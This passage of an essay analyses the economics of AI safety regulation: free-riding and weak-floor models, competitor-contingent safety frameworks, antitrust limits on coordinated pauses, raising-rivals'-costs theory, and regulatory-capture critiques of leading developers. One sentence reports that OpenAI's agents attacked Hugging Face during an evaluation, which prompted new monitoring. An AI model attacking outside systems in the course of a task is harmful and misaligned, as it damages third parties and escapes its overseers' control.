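Ronnen and Valletti studied competitors, whereas *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies two companies that work on the same product in turn. A developer creates a general-purpose model, and an application builder adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

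First, a regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make its model, and the builder chooses how much safety to add. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and a company that adds an amount *x* of safety pays *x*², so each further improvement costs more than the last. The table applies this to Laufer and colleagues' example floors, assuming the two companies split the revenue equally.

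| Rule | Developer adds | Builder adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Builder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the builder only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the builder | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. If a rule sets a floor of 0.49 for the builder, the developer knows that the builder must reach it even without help, so the developer adds nothing and saves its money. The builder does all the work for almost no profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than before. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak floor on the builder has this effect however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share.

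Floors on both companies double the level of safety and raise both profits. The companies could not reach this result by trusting each other. If the developer added 0.50 to safety, relying on the builder's promise, the builder would do best by adding only 0.25. It would then earn 0.313 and the developer 0.125, which is less than the developer earns with no rule. Knowing this, the developer would not take the risk. The law works as a commitment device because it stops the builder from breaking its promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies publicly call for regulation.

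The model has no rival developers of general-purpose AI, so it cannot show whether a minimum safety standard stops one from undercutting another. It supports the narrower point that a developer may want a rule binding the companies that build on its AI. It also assumes that safer products earn more, which is doubtful for safeguards that protect only people other than the customer.

The model also gives a reason to be suspicious of some industry requests. In the model, a developer that persuades lawmakers to regulate only the uses of AI can pass the cost of safety to its customers and earn more, while the final product becomes less safe. The state frontier laws and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act avoid this problem by placing their main duties on developers.

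### Safety commitments that depend on competitors

Theoretical models can show that companies have an incentive to skip safeguards, but only their behaviour is evidence of whether they act on it. The best documentary evidence comes from safety frameworks that make a company's protections depend on what its competitors do.

The April 2025 clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to a competitor, and OpenAI promises to stay more protective than that competitor. But this promise sets no fixed minimum for OpenAI's own standards. If the competitor kept cutting its safeguards, OpenAI could keep cutting its own as long as they remained more protective.

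The clause had little practical effect when OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reported that even without safeguards, the company's best models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. That had changed by August 2026, when OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's Astra model had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In the breach, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

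According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, much more than the 5% Amodei gave for classifiers. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest a competitor could save a good deal by skipping both safeguards. OpenAI accepted the expense after a public failure, so incidents can make a company more cautious despite competitive pressure.

OpenAI also publishes a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. This document describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI could legally drop those practices in response to a competitor unless a stronger mandate required them.

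In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic expects to meet, whatever other developers do, the standard it recommends for the whole industry on models that could help an individual make known chemical or biological weapons. Its plans fall short of its recommendations for models that could help a well-funded team design new chemical or biological weapons.

For those more capable models, Anthropic promises to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even attackers with ample money and staff would be unlikely to break through. That would probably require security at about the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It would prefer that third parties oversee all relevant frontier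 developers and decide whether each one's safety case is good enough.

Because Anthropic wrote both its own plan and its recommendation, the difference between them is only a rough measure of the protection that a common rule might add. These documents also show companies qualifying their promises, which is weaker evidence than a company switching off a working safeguard because a competitor lacked one.

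OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and described the decision as commercially costly, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But the company argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and proposed limits that every leading developer would follow.

### The race to the top

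Amodei gives a reason to doubt that competition always puts safer companies at a disadvantage. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. Once a few have done so, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

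In the two-firm example, a good reputation would be another reason to safeguard. If the reputation were worth more than 10, each firm would safeguard without any law. If it were worth 6, the expected fine would need to exceed only 4. A race to the top therefore makes a mandate easier to enforce. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation as well as a race to the top.

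The spread of embedded evaluators is a possible example. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own first phase in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The timing fits Amodei's account, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had to answer for the Hugging Face incident, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

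The mechanism probably works best for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can find out whether a company admits independent evaluators, but is unlikely to know that the company has made its classifiers cheaper and less accurate. The mechanism also has less effect on followers whose staff and customers care mainly about price or capability, and these are the companies most likely to skip safeguards.

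Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic competes at the front, its example encourages other companies to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully. He considers this a bad bargain because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and that his strategy works best for the company in the lead.

### Whether companies could agree among themselves

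Since both firms in the example gain when both safeguard, they could agree to do so. Either could earn more in the first year by breaking the agreement, but because they compete year after year, cheating would also reduce later profits. Suppose a firm that cheats earns 60 once, after which both firms skip safeguards and earn 45 a year. Compared with keeping the agreement, the cheater gains 10 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year. The agreement holds if each firm values next year's profit at two-thirds or more of this year's and can quickly detect cheating. Firms that expect a brief technical lead to decide the whole race would care less about later years, so their agreement would be fragile.

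American antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that courts could treat a coordinated delay as a restriction on output, which can be illegal whatever the companies' reasons. Even when courts weigh the reasons for an agreement, public safety arguments tend to do badly. The article is not neutral, since it was written by people who advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject. It reports that antitrust law has made the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint body, cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, which is the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Forum's members have not discussed how to counter it.

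The same problem can limit government testing. An executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before release. Just Security notes that a company willing to allow more time might not do so, because it would fall behind competitors if it acted alone. Yet its lawyers might advise against arranging a longer period with those competitors.

A lawsuit soon showed that the risk was real. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs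 do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they argue that Congress has granted no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to act.

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption in July. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about specified AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI if their only purpose is to reduce those risks. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before coordinating a delay, but would not need its approval.

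If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose played at most an insubstantial part. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger. The bill states that its protection for information sharing does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts. It does not say the same for coordinated delays, so preventing those practices there would depend mostly on the purpose test. The public could not see the companies' notices.

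In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation and listed Google among its supporters. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also sought to put a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, criticised the industry's request for an exemption as "a ruse".

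Their suspicion is reasonable, because a delay that gives companies time to test a model also protects them from competing with it. Courts would struggle to separate the two effects when the same executives intended both. An exemption would also let the companies choose their own safety standard.

The Schiff-Banks bill would not require anyone to take part either. The Frontier Model Forum has no startup members, and SpaceXAI does not belong to it. If the leaders agreed to adopt safeguards and one capable follower stayed out, the follower would earn 60 and the leader 35 in the two-firm example, just as if a law had exempted the follower. A mandate can bind a company that refuses to join. A statute that ordered the delay would also weaken the plaintiffs' argument that nobody compelled the delay.

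## The objection that mandates raise rivals' costs

Because a mandate can bind companies that refuse to join, it could also appeal to a company that wants to weaken its competitors. Economists explained how this can happen long before anyone proposed rules for AI. Their theory makes the suspicion of leading developers more precise and shows when it should not hold.

### Why industries ask for regulation

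In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, rather than having it imposed on them to protect the public. A government can do things for companies that they cannot easily do alone, such as keeping out new competitors.

Airlines are a standard example. American airlines once needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, notes that in 40 years the board never approved a new major long-distance airline, then called a trunk carrier.

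Companies can win such rules even when the public loses more than the companies gain. Suppose a rule earns five companies an extra $20 million each and costs 100 million customers $2 each. The customers lose $200 million, twice what the companies gain. The companies can still win because each has enough at stake to hire lobbyists, while hardly any customer will write a letter over $2.

Politicians still need a reason they can give in public. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle used laws banning Sunday alcohol sales to explain where that reason can come from. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups didn't have to cooperate for the law to serve both.

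R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that people inside an industry may share their concerns.

Anthropic could be both sincere and self-interested, so evidence that its executives are sincere does not answer the objection. When several rules would be effective, someone who truly fears AI-designed weapons may still favour the one that is easiest for their own company and hardest for its competitors, perhaps without noticing.

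### How a competitor's higher costs become profit

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might prefer raising its competitors' costs to starting a price war. A company that sells below cost to ruin its competitors loses money straight away and may never get it back. Raising their costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. That description fits a rule that formalises what a leading company already does, and Anthropic described SB 53 as such a rule.

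Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small ones. Each small firm takes the price as given and produces until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals that price. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers. If the small firms' marginal costs rise, they produce less at any given price and leave more customers to the dominant firm. It can then charge more without selling less. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

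The size of the price rise follows from the model if the dominant firm keeps its output fixed. Let *p* be the percentage rise in the price and *c* the percentage rise in the small firms' marginal cost. Three other numbers matter:

- *e*, the elasticity of demand: the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%
- *s*, the elasticity of the small firms' supply: the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%
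- *m*, the dominant firm's share of the market

Customers cut their purchases by *e* × *p*. The small firms respond to the gap between their extra cost and the extra price, so their output falls by *s* × (*c* − *p*). They supply only 1 − *m* of the market, so total supply falls by *s*(1 − *m*)(*c* − *p*). The market balances when the two reductions are equal:

*e* × *p* = *s*(1 − *m*)(*c* − *p*)

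Solving for the price rise gives:

*p* = *c* / (1 + *e* / (*s*(1 − *m*)))

Suppose customers buy 100 units at $100 each, 60 from the dominant firm and 40 from the small ones, and a new rule raises the small firms' marginal cost by 9%, or $9. Let *e* be 1 and *s* be 2. The bottom of the fraction is then 1 + 1/(2 × 0.4), or 2.25, so the price rises by 9%/2.25, or 4%, to $104.

Customers now buy 96 units. The small firms sell 36 and the dominant firm still sells 60, but it receives $240 more for them. Its profit rises as long as the rule adds less than $4 per unit, or 4% of the original price, to its average cost. So a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule raises its competitors' costs by enough more.

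The gain depends heavily on the market. The table shows how the price responds to the same 9% cost increase when one number changes.

| Market | Price rise |
|---|---|
| The example above (*e* = 1, *s* = 2, *m* = 0.6) | 4.0% |
| Customers barely react to price (*e* = 0.2) | 7.2% |
| Customers react strongly to price (*e* = 3) | 1.9% |
| Small firms adjust their output less (*s* = 1) | 2.6% |
| Dominant firm has 90% of the market (*m* = 0.9) | 1.5% |

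The near-monopolist in the last row gains little from raising its competitors' marginal costs because they supply only a tenth of the market, so a cut in their output hardly affects the price.

AI has no single dominant firm either. According to R Street, the technological lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind. If the leaders compete, each will produce more when the price rises, which limits the increase. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) also covers this case. If the leaders' supply also has an elasticity of 2 and the rule doesn't affect their costs, the paper's equations give a price rise of 2.4% in the example instead of 4%.

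They also found that a group of competing firms can profit from a rule that raises the group's own costs. This happens when the rule greatly raises the cost of the last units they produce but raises their average cost less. The price then rises more than the average cost does, and every firm sells a little less. No firm would have cut its output alone, because the others would have taken its customers, so the rule has the same effect as a cartel agreement.

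This result matters for the proposals to slow AI development, because it suggests that developers who support a rule that binds them don't necessarily expect to lose by it. A compulsory pause would fall mostly on the leaders rather than on followers, but if every leader must wait, each can spend less on racing the others and earn more from the models it already sells. The comparison is loose, because a pause limits improvements to models and not the quantity sold. Followers below the threshold could also use the time to catch up, which would cost the leaders some of that profit.

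### Fixed costs and companies that never start

The formula applies to costs that grow with output. Safety classifiers are such a cost, because developers run them on users' requests. Amodei reported that classifiers add 5% to the cost of inference for some models. If that figure holds for a follower whose whole marginal cost is inference, a law requiring classifiers would raise the price by about 2.2% in the first example. A leader that already ran them would pay nothing more.

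Most duties in the American state laws impose fixed costs. A developer spends about as much on writing a safety framework whether it answers a million requests or a billion. These costs leave marginal cost unchanged, so a follower that stays in business has no reason to produce less, and the price doesn't change. The leader, which also pays to comply, can therefore benefit only if the cost drives competitors out or keeps new ones from entering.

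Suppose compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a leader with sales of $10 billion. A startup that expected an annual profit of $8 million would now lose $2 million, so its founders would probably not go ahead. If they had expected a profit of $30 million, they would still go ahead, and the leader would face the same competition as before.

Salop and colleagues argue that keeping newcomers out is also politically easier than hurting established competitors. An established company has already spent money it can't recover, so it has more to lose and will fight harder. A newcomer can still invest elsewhere, and a company that doesn't exist yet has no lobbyists. They call excluding newcomers a "better buy" because it meets less opposition, even though a newcomer's output would have lowered the price just as much.

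By this logic, a leader seeking protection should want a law that is easy for existing competitors to comply with and hard for new ones. SB 53 does not fit that description well, because it exempts small newcomers from most of its duties until their revenue passes $500 million, when a $10 million compliance cost would be only 2% of revenue. The objection is stronger against a law that has a low compute threshold and no exemption for small companies, or one that requires a separate assessment of every model. The cost of compliance for small developers has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the theory.

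### The charge from investors and free-market critics

Critics began accusing AI companies of seeking regulatory capture soon after the companies first asked for regulation. Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) used Yandle's theory to describe AI executives as bootleggers who would profit if regulation protected their companies from startups and open-source competition.

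The most prominent accuser since then has been David Sacks, also a venture capitalist, who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI in 2025. On 14 October 2025, about two weeks after California enacted SB 53, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

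Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, reports that Clark said in the essay he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. A week later Amodei issued *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He offered to work with anyone serious about the technology's risks and benefits, and emphasised that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance on the need to promote useful applications.

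The accusation is harder to apply to SB 53, because the law puts few duties on startups. Many startups also build their products on the leading developers' models. A leader that wanted to protect its market would have reason to burden the few startups training competing models, but it would lose sales if it harmed the startups that are its customers.

In October 2026 Sacks made a more specific criticism, this time of a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that the draft set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's. Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable if the bill covered only true frontier companies, but that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

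A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run just above the threshold costs $40 million today, and the price of computing halves every year. In three years the same run would cost $5 million, which many startups could afford. Whether this is a flaw depends on how dangerous the newly covered models are, not on how little they cost to train.

When Amodei published his five principles for legislation in November, Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him arguing that the plan would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

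This is the fixed-cost version of the objection, and it depends on which models the law requires companies to assess. If each model needed a $2 million assessment, a leader with one family of models might pay once, while a company with 50 specialised models would pay $100 million. If the law covered only models above a high compute threshold, most of the 50 would need no assessment. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have also long worried about small models, especially those that users can download and alter.

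Sacks also thinks AI is less dangerous than Amodei does. In September 2026 he suggested that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This belief supports much of his case, because a costly rule against a negligible risk would protect the leading companies and hardly anyone else. He prefers product liability to an approval system, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

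R Street gives a commercial reason for leading AI companies to seek government protection now. It reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that newcomers have matched or beaten the leaders' models. The leaders also know more about the technology than lawmakers do, so they can influence details such as the definition of a covered developer. R Street's evidence shows motive and opportunity, but not that any particular AI rule came about this way.

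Other critics on the right worry about who will be allowed to use the best models. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture scheme" and warns that the government could reserve advanced models for a few favoured companies. Such a restriction could harm competition without raising anyone's compliance costs. A software company with access to the best model could outperform one without it, even if neither trained models itself.

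### The dispute over open models

Supporters of open-weight models have a particular reason to fear mandates, because a law requiring permanent safeguards could make open release impossible. A developer cannot keep classifiers running on copies that other people control. A closed developer could comply, and its costs would rise only a little. In the economic model, this amounts to an unlimited increase in the open competitor's cost.

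Yann LeCun made this argument in October 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was releasing its models' weights for others to use. He accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying for regulatory capture, and warned that a few companies would control AI if open models disappeared.

The argument resurfaced on 24 July 2026, when a coalition of 25 companies published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict downloadable models prematurely. Google and OpenAI soon joined. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Critics accused Anthropic of quietly lobbying for restrictions that would also hurt its Chinese competitors. The State of AI quotes Amodei's reply that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights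 models".

His denial does not rule out a rule that falls short of a ban but has much the same effect. The list of signatories, however, does not fit the capture theory well. Google and OpenAI also make their money mainly from closed models, so restrictions on open ones should help them as much as Anthropic. If leading developers were jointly trying to suppress this competition, two of the largest would have had little reason to sign. They may have signed because it did them no harm and isolated a competitor, or because they release some open models themselves. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, since it sells chips to people who run them.

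### Critics who want stronger rules

Many who accuse the companies of capture favour regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

Karpf argues that Amodei supports regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, which puts Karpf's view close to Yandle's. He also sees a danger in Amodei's proposal for evaluators who work inside the companies. If the evaluators earn much less than the employees around them, many will hope to be hired by the company. If the companies' funders pay them equally well, they will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's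 relationship with its client Enron.

He worries that the people who apply a rule could be captured, even if the rule itself is well written. This would also help the leading companies in a different way from the one Salop and Scheffman described, because evaluators who were lenient with a large company and strict with its smaller competitors would raise only the competitors' costs.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics from both camps issued a joint statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories included the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich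 zum Börsenstart*.

The signatories probably did not all mean the same thing by "self-serving". Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, can read it as a complaint about rules that burden competitors. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns to stop development, and can read it as a complaint about rules that are too weak. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the statement, leaned towards the second reading. It had itself accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

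A company could both support a rule that hurts competitors and remove the parts that would hurt itself. But the two complaints call for opposite remedies, so the length of the list doesn't show how well supported the claim is that mandates raise rivals' costs.

Some of the signatories also compete with Anthropic or work with companies that do. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. Joseph Jacks founded OSS Capital, which invests in open-source companies. Many others are academics with no obvious commercial interest. An interest is a reason to check the claims of Sacks and Wolf as much as Amodei's, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

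### When a rule helps both incumbents and the public

Salop and colleagues acknowledged that a rule may benefit consumers and a group of producers at the same time, and they found little conclusive evidence that the pursuit of profit alone explained laws such as those on food and drug safety. Their method works better for ruling capture out than for proving it. If a rule could not plausibly raise competitors' costs and increase its supporters' profits, those profits cannot explain their support. If it could, the motive remains possible but unproven.

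The free-riding argument makes the evidence even harder to interpret. In the first example, the rule added $9 to the small firms' costs. If that $9 pays for a safeguard the dominant firm already had, the rule ends free-riding and raises rivals' costs at the same time, and prices and profits don't show whether the rule is worth having.

That depends on how much the safeguard is worth to everyone else. In the example, customers lose about $392, because they pay more and buy slightly less. The small firms lose about $190. The dominant firm gains $240 if its own costs don't change. In that case, customers and firms together are $342 worse off.

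The rule leaves society $658 better off if the safeguard prevents an average of $1,000 of harm to people outside the market, and $342 worse off if the safeguard does nothing. The dominant firm makes $240 either way, so lawmakers can't tell from its profit whether the rule helps or harms society.

The profit is still a reason to look for a cheaper rule. If another design prevented the same $1,000 of harm and added only $3 to the small firms' costs, the public would do better and the dominant firm would gain less. A dominant firm that helps write the law therefore has little reason to suggest such a design.

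## The opposite worry that industry influence weakens the rules

Developers that help write a law can also use their influence to weaken it. Many critics think this is the more likely form of capture. They expect a legal minimum too low to change much, or no minimum at all, rather than strict rules that crush startups.

### What policy experts feared in early 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. They found the experts through their employers, published lists, web searches and referrals. Most worked in the United States, as congressional staff, academics, or staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

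The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
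| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for technical expertise and fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsoring content and events, and cultivating journalists | 7 |

The numbers are counts of interviews in which a channel came up, and they don't measure how much it changed any law. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers.

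Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and rules that move duties from developers to the businesses using their models. Laufer and colleagues showed how a weak rule that shifts duties in this way can make the final product less safe.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to hurt competitors. One said developers were not yet trying to build legal barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. Another thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

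Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence. Wei and colleagues warned that accusations of capture can be premature while lawmakers are still debating the rules.

### What has changed since the interviews

At the time, no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. Three American states have since enacted laws on frontier AI, and the European Commission can now fine developers. The fear that there would be no rules has not come true in those places, but there is still concern that the rules will be weak.

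The commercial reason for dismissing the theory that companies seek rules to burden their rivals has also weakened. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and the leading developers have large businesses to protect. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how companies influence policy than of what they want from it today.

Opponents of any minimum safety standard now also cite competition between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety oversight so that it can win the AI race. Governments face a free-riding problem here, because each fears that its own rules will help a rival country, and all may end up with fewer safeguards than they want.

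Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. The articles covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, according to AI Accountability Lab's summary of the paper. Using a list of 27 mechanisms, the researchers found 249 instances. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications.

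Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their count does not measure how much capture took place. Some of their mechanisms are violations or disputed readings of existing privacy, copyright and labour laws, and a company can break copyright law without influencing any rule. They also describe President Trump's order on state AI laws as a ban, although the order cannot repeal those laws.

Their account of the European Code of Practice is closer to what the interviewees feared. They report, citing earlier research, that successive drafts weakened the Code until its protections for human rights became optional. The final version still requires signatories to examine their models for the most severe risks, so if industry pressure weakened the Code, it did so unevenly.

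### When the leader moves before the regulator

A company can influence a standard without lobbying if it acts before the regulator does. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, modelled a market with one high-quality and one low-quality firm. If the regulator moves first, its minimum standard leads both firms to improve their products and lower their prices, much as in Ronnen's model. Society gains, but the firms' combined profits fall because their products become more alike. If the high-quality firm commits to a quality level first, the regulator sets a weaker standard and society gains less.

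A simple market of this kind shows how that can happen. Suppose buyers' willingness to pay for quality is spread evenly from zero to a maximum. Each firm pays a fixed cost that rises with the square of its quality, and extra units cost nothing to make. The regulator chooses the quality floor that maximizes the total benefit to buyers and firms. In the table, the leader's quality, the leader's profit and the total benefit each equal 100 when there is no rule, and the follower's quality is on the same scale as the leader's.

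| | Leader's quality | Follower's quality | Leader's profit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| Regulator moves first | 104 | 38 | 65 | 107 |
| Leader commits first | 96 | 37 | 66 | 103 |

When the regulator moves first, it sets the floor at 38, the most the follower can afford. The leader then improves its product to 104 to stay ahead.

When the leader moves first, it commits to a quality of only 96. Its product is now closer to the follower's, so the two compete harder on price, and the follower earns too little to survive with a floor of 38. If the follower closed, buyers would face a monopoly, so the regulator lowers the floor to 37. The leader earns slightly more than it would have if the regulator had moved first, and society loses more than half of what it would have gained from regulation. Nearly all of that loss comes from the leader's lower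 quality, because the floor barely moves.

The published version of the paper, *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000), warns against long delays between a law that calls for a standard and the standard itself. The FRONTIER Act could create such a delay, because the Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks only after Congress passed the bill. In the meantime, developers could settle on practices that the department would find hard to reject.

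### Whether the companies' frameworks became the standard

The leading developers published safety frameworks well before three states required large developers to have one. A think tank executive had already told Wei and colleagues that the companies' announcements were in effect setting the agenda for regulation.

A former congressional staffer explained that a large company might want the law to codify its existing practices because it would avoid new spending while its competitors had to reach its level. Such a law could raise rivals' costs and still be too weak to protect the public well.

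Suppose each leader spends $5 million a year on safeguards, a follower spends nothing, and the public would benefit from every company spending up to $12 million. A law that requires $5 million is better than no law, because the follower must now protect people too, but it leaves each company $7 million short of the best level. A rule can therefore do some good even if critics are right that it merely codifies existing practice. Its supporters are comparing it with no law, rather than with the stronger law the critics have in mind.

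California's SB 53 does not guarantee even the $5 million in this example, because each company writes its own commitments. The law makes the practice of publishing a framework mandatory but largely leaves the protections in it up to the company.

Lutz and colleagues' model only partly fits this history. In the model, the leader makes a commitment it cannot take back, whereas AI developers can rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A regulator has less reason to adapt a standard to a promise the company may later drop.

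The regulator in the model also lowers the standard for every company so that the follower can stay in business. American lawmakers dealt with that problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties, which protected those companies without weakening the rules for the leaders.

The biggest difference is that the model's regulator chooses only how high to set the standard, while lawmakers also choose what kind of duty to impose. The companies' frameworks may have had more influence on the kind of duty. They provided a ready-made one, to write and follow a plan, which is easier to legislate than a required level of protection. Lawmakers did have an alternative, since Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks whatever they committed to in their plans.

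### When early action leads to stricter rules

Early action by a company can also strengthen a standard. Thomas Lyon, one of the model's three authors, gave an example in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003). DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1987 an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, called for halving production. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999. Governments tightened the protocol in 1990 to require a complete phase-out by 2000.

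DuPont had shown that the goal was affordable, and many observers credited the company with prompting the stricter rule. DuPont also led the market for substitutes, so it profited from a rule that hurt its competitors. Lyon thought the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition.

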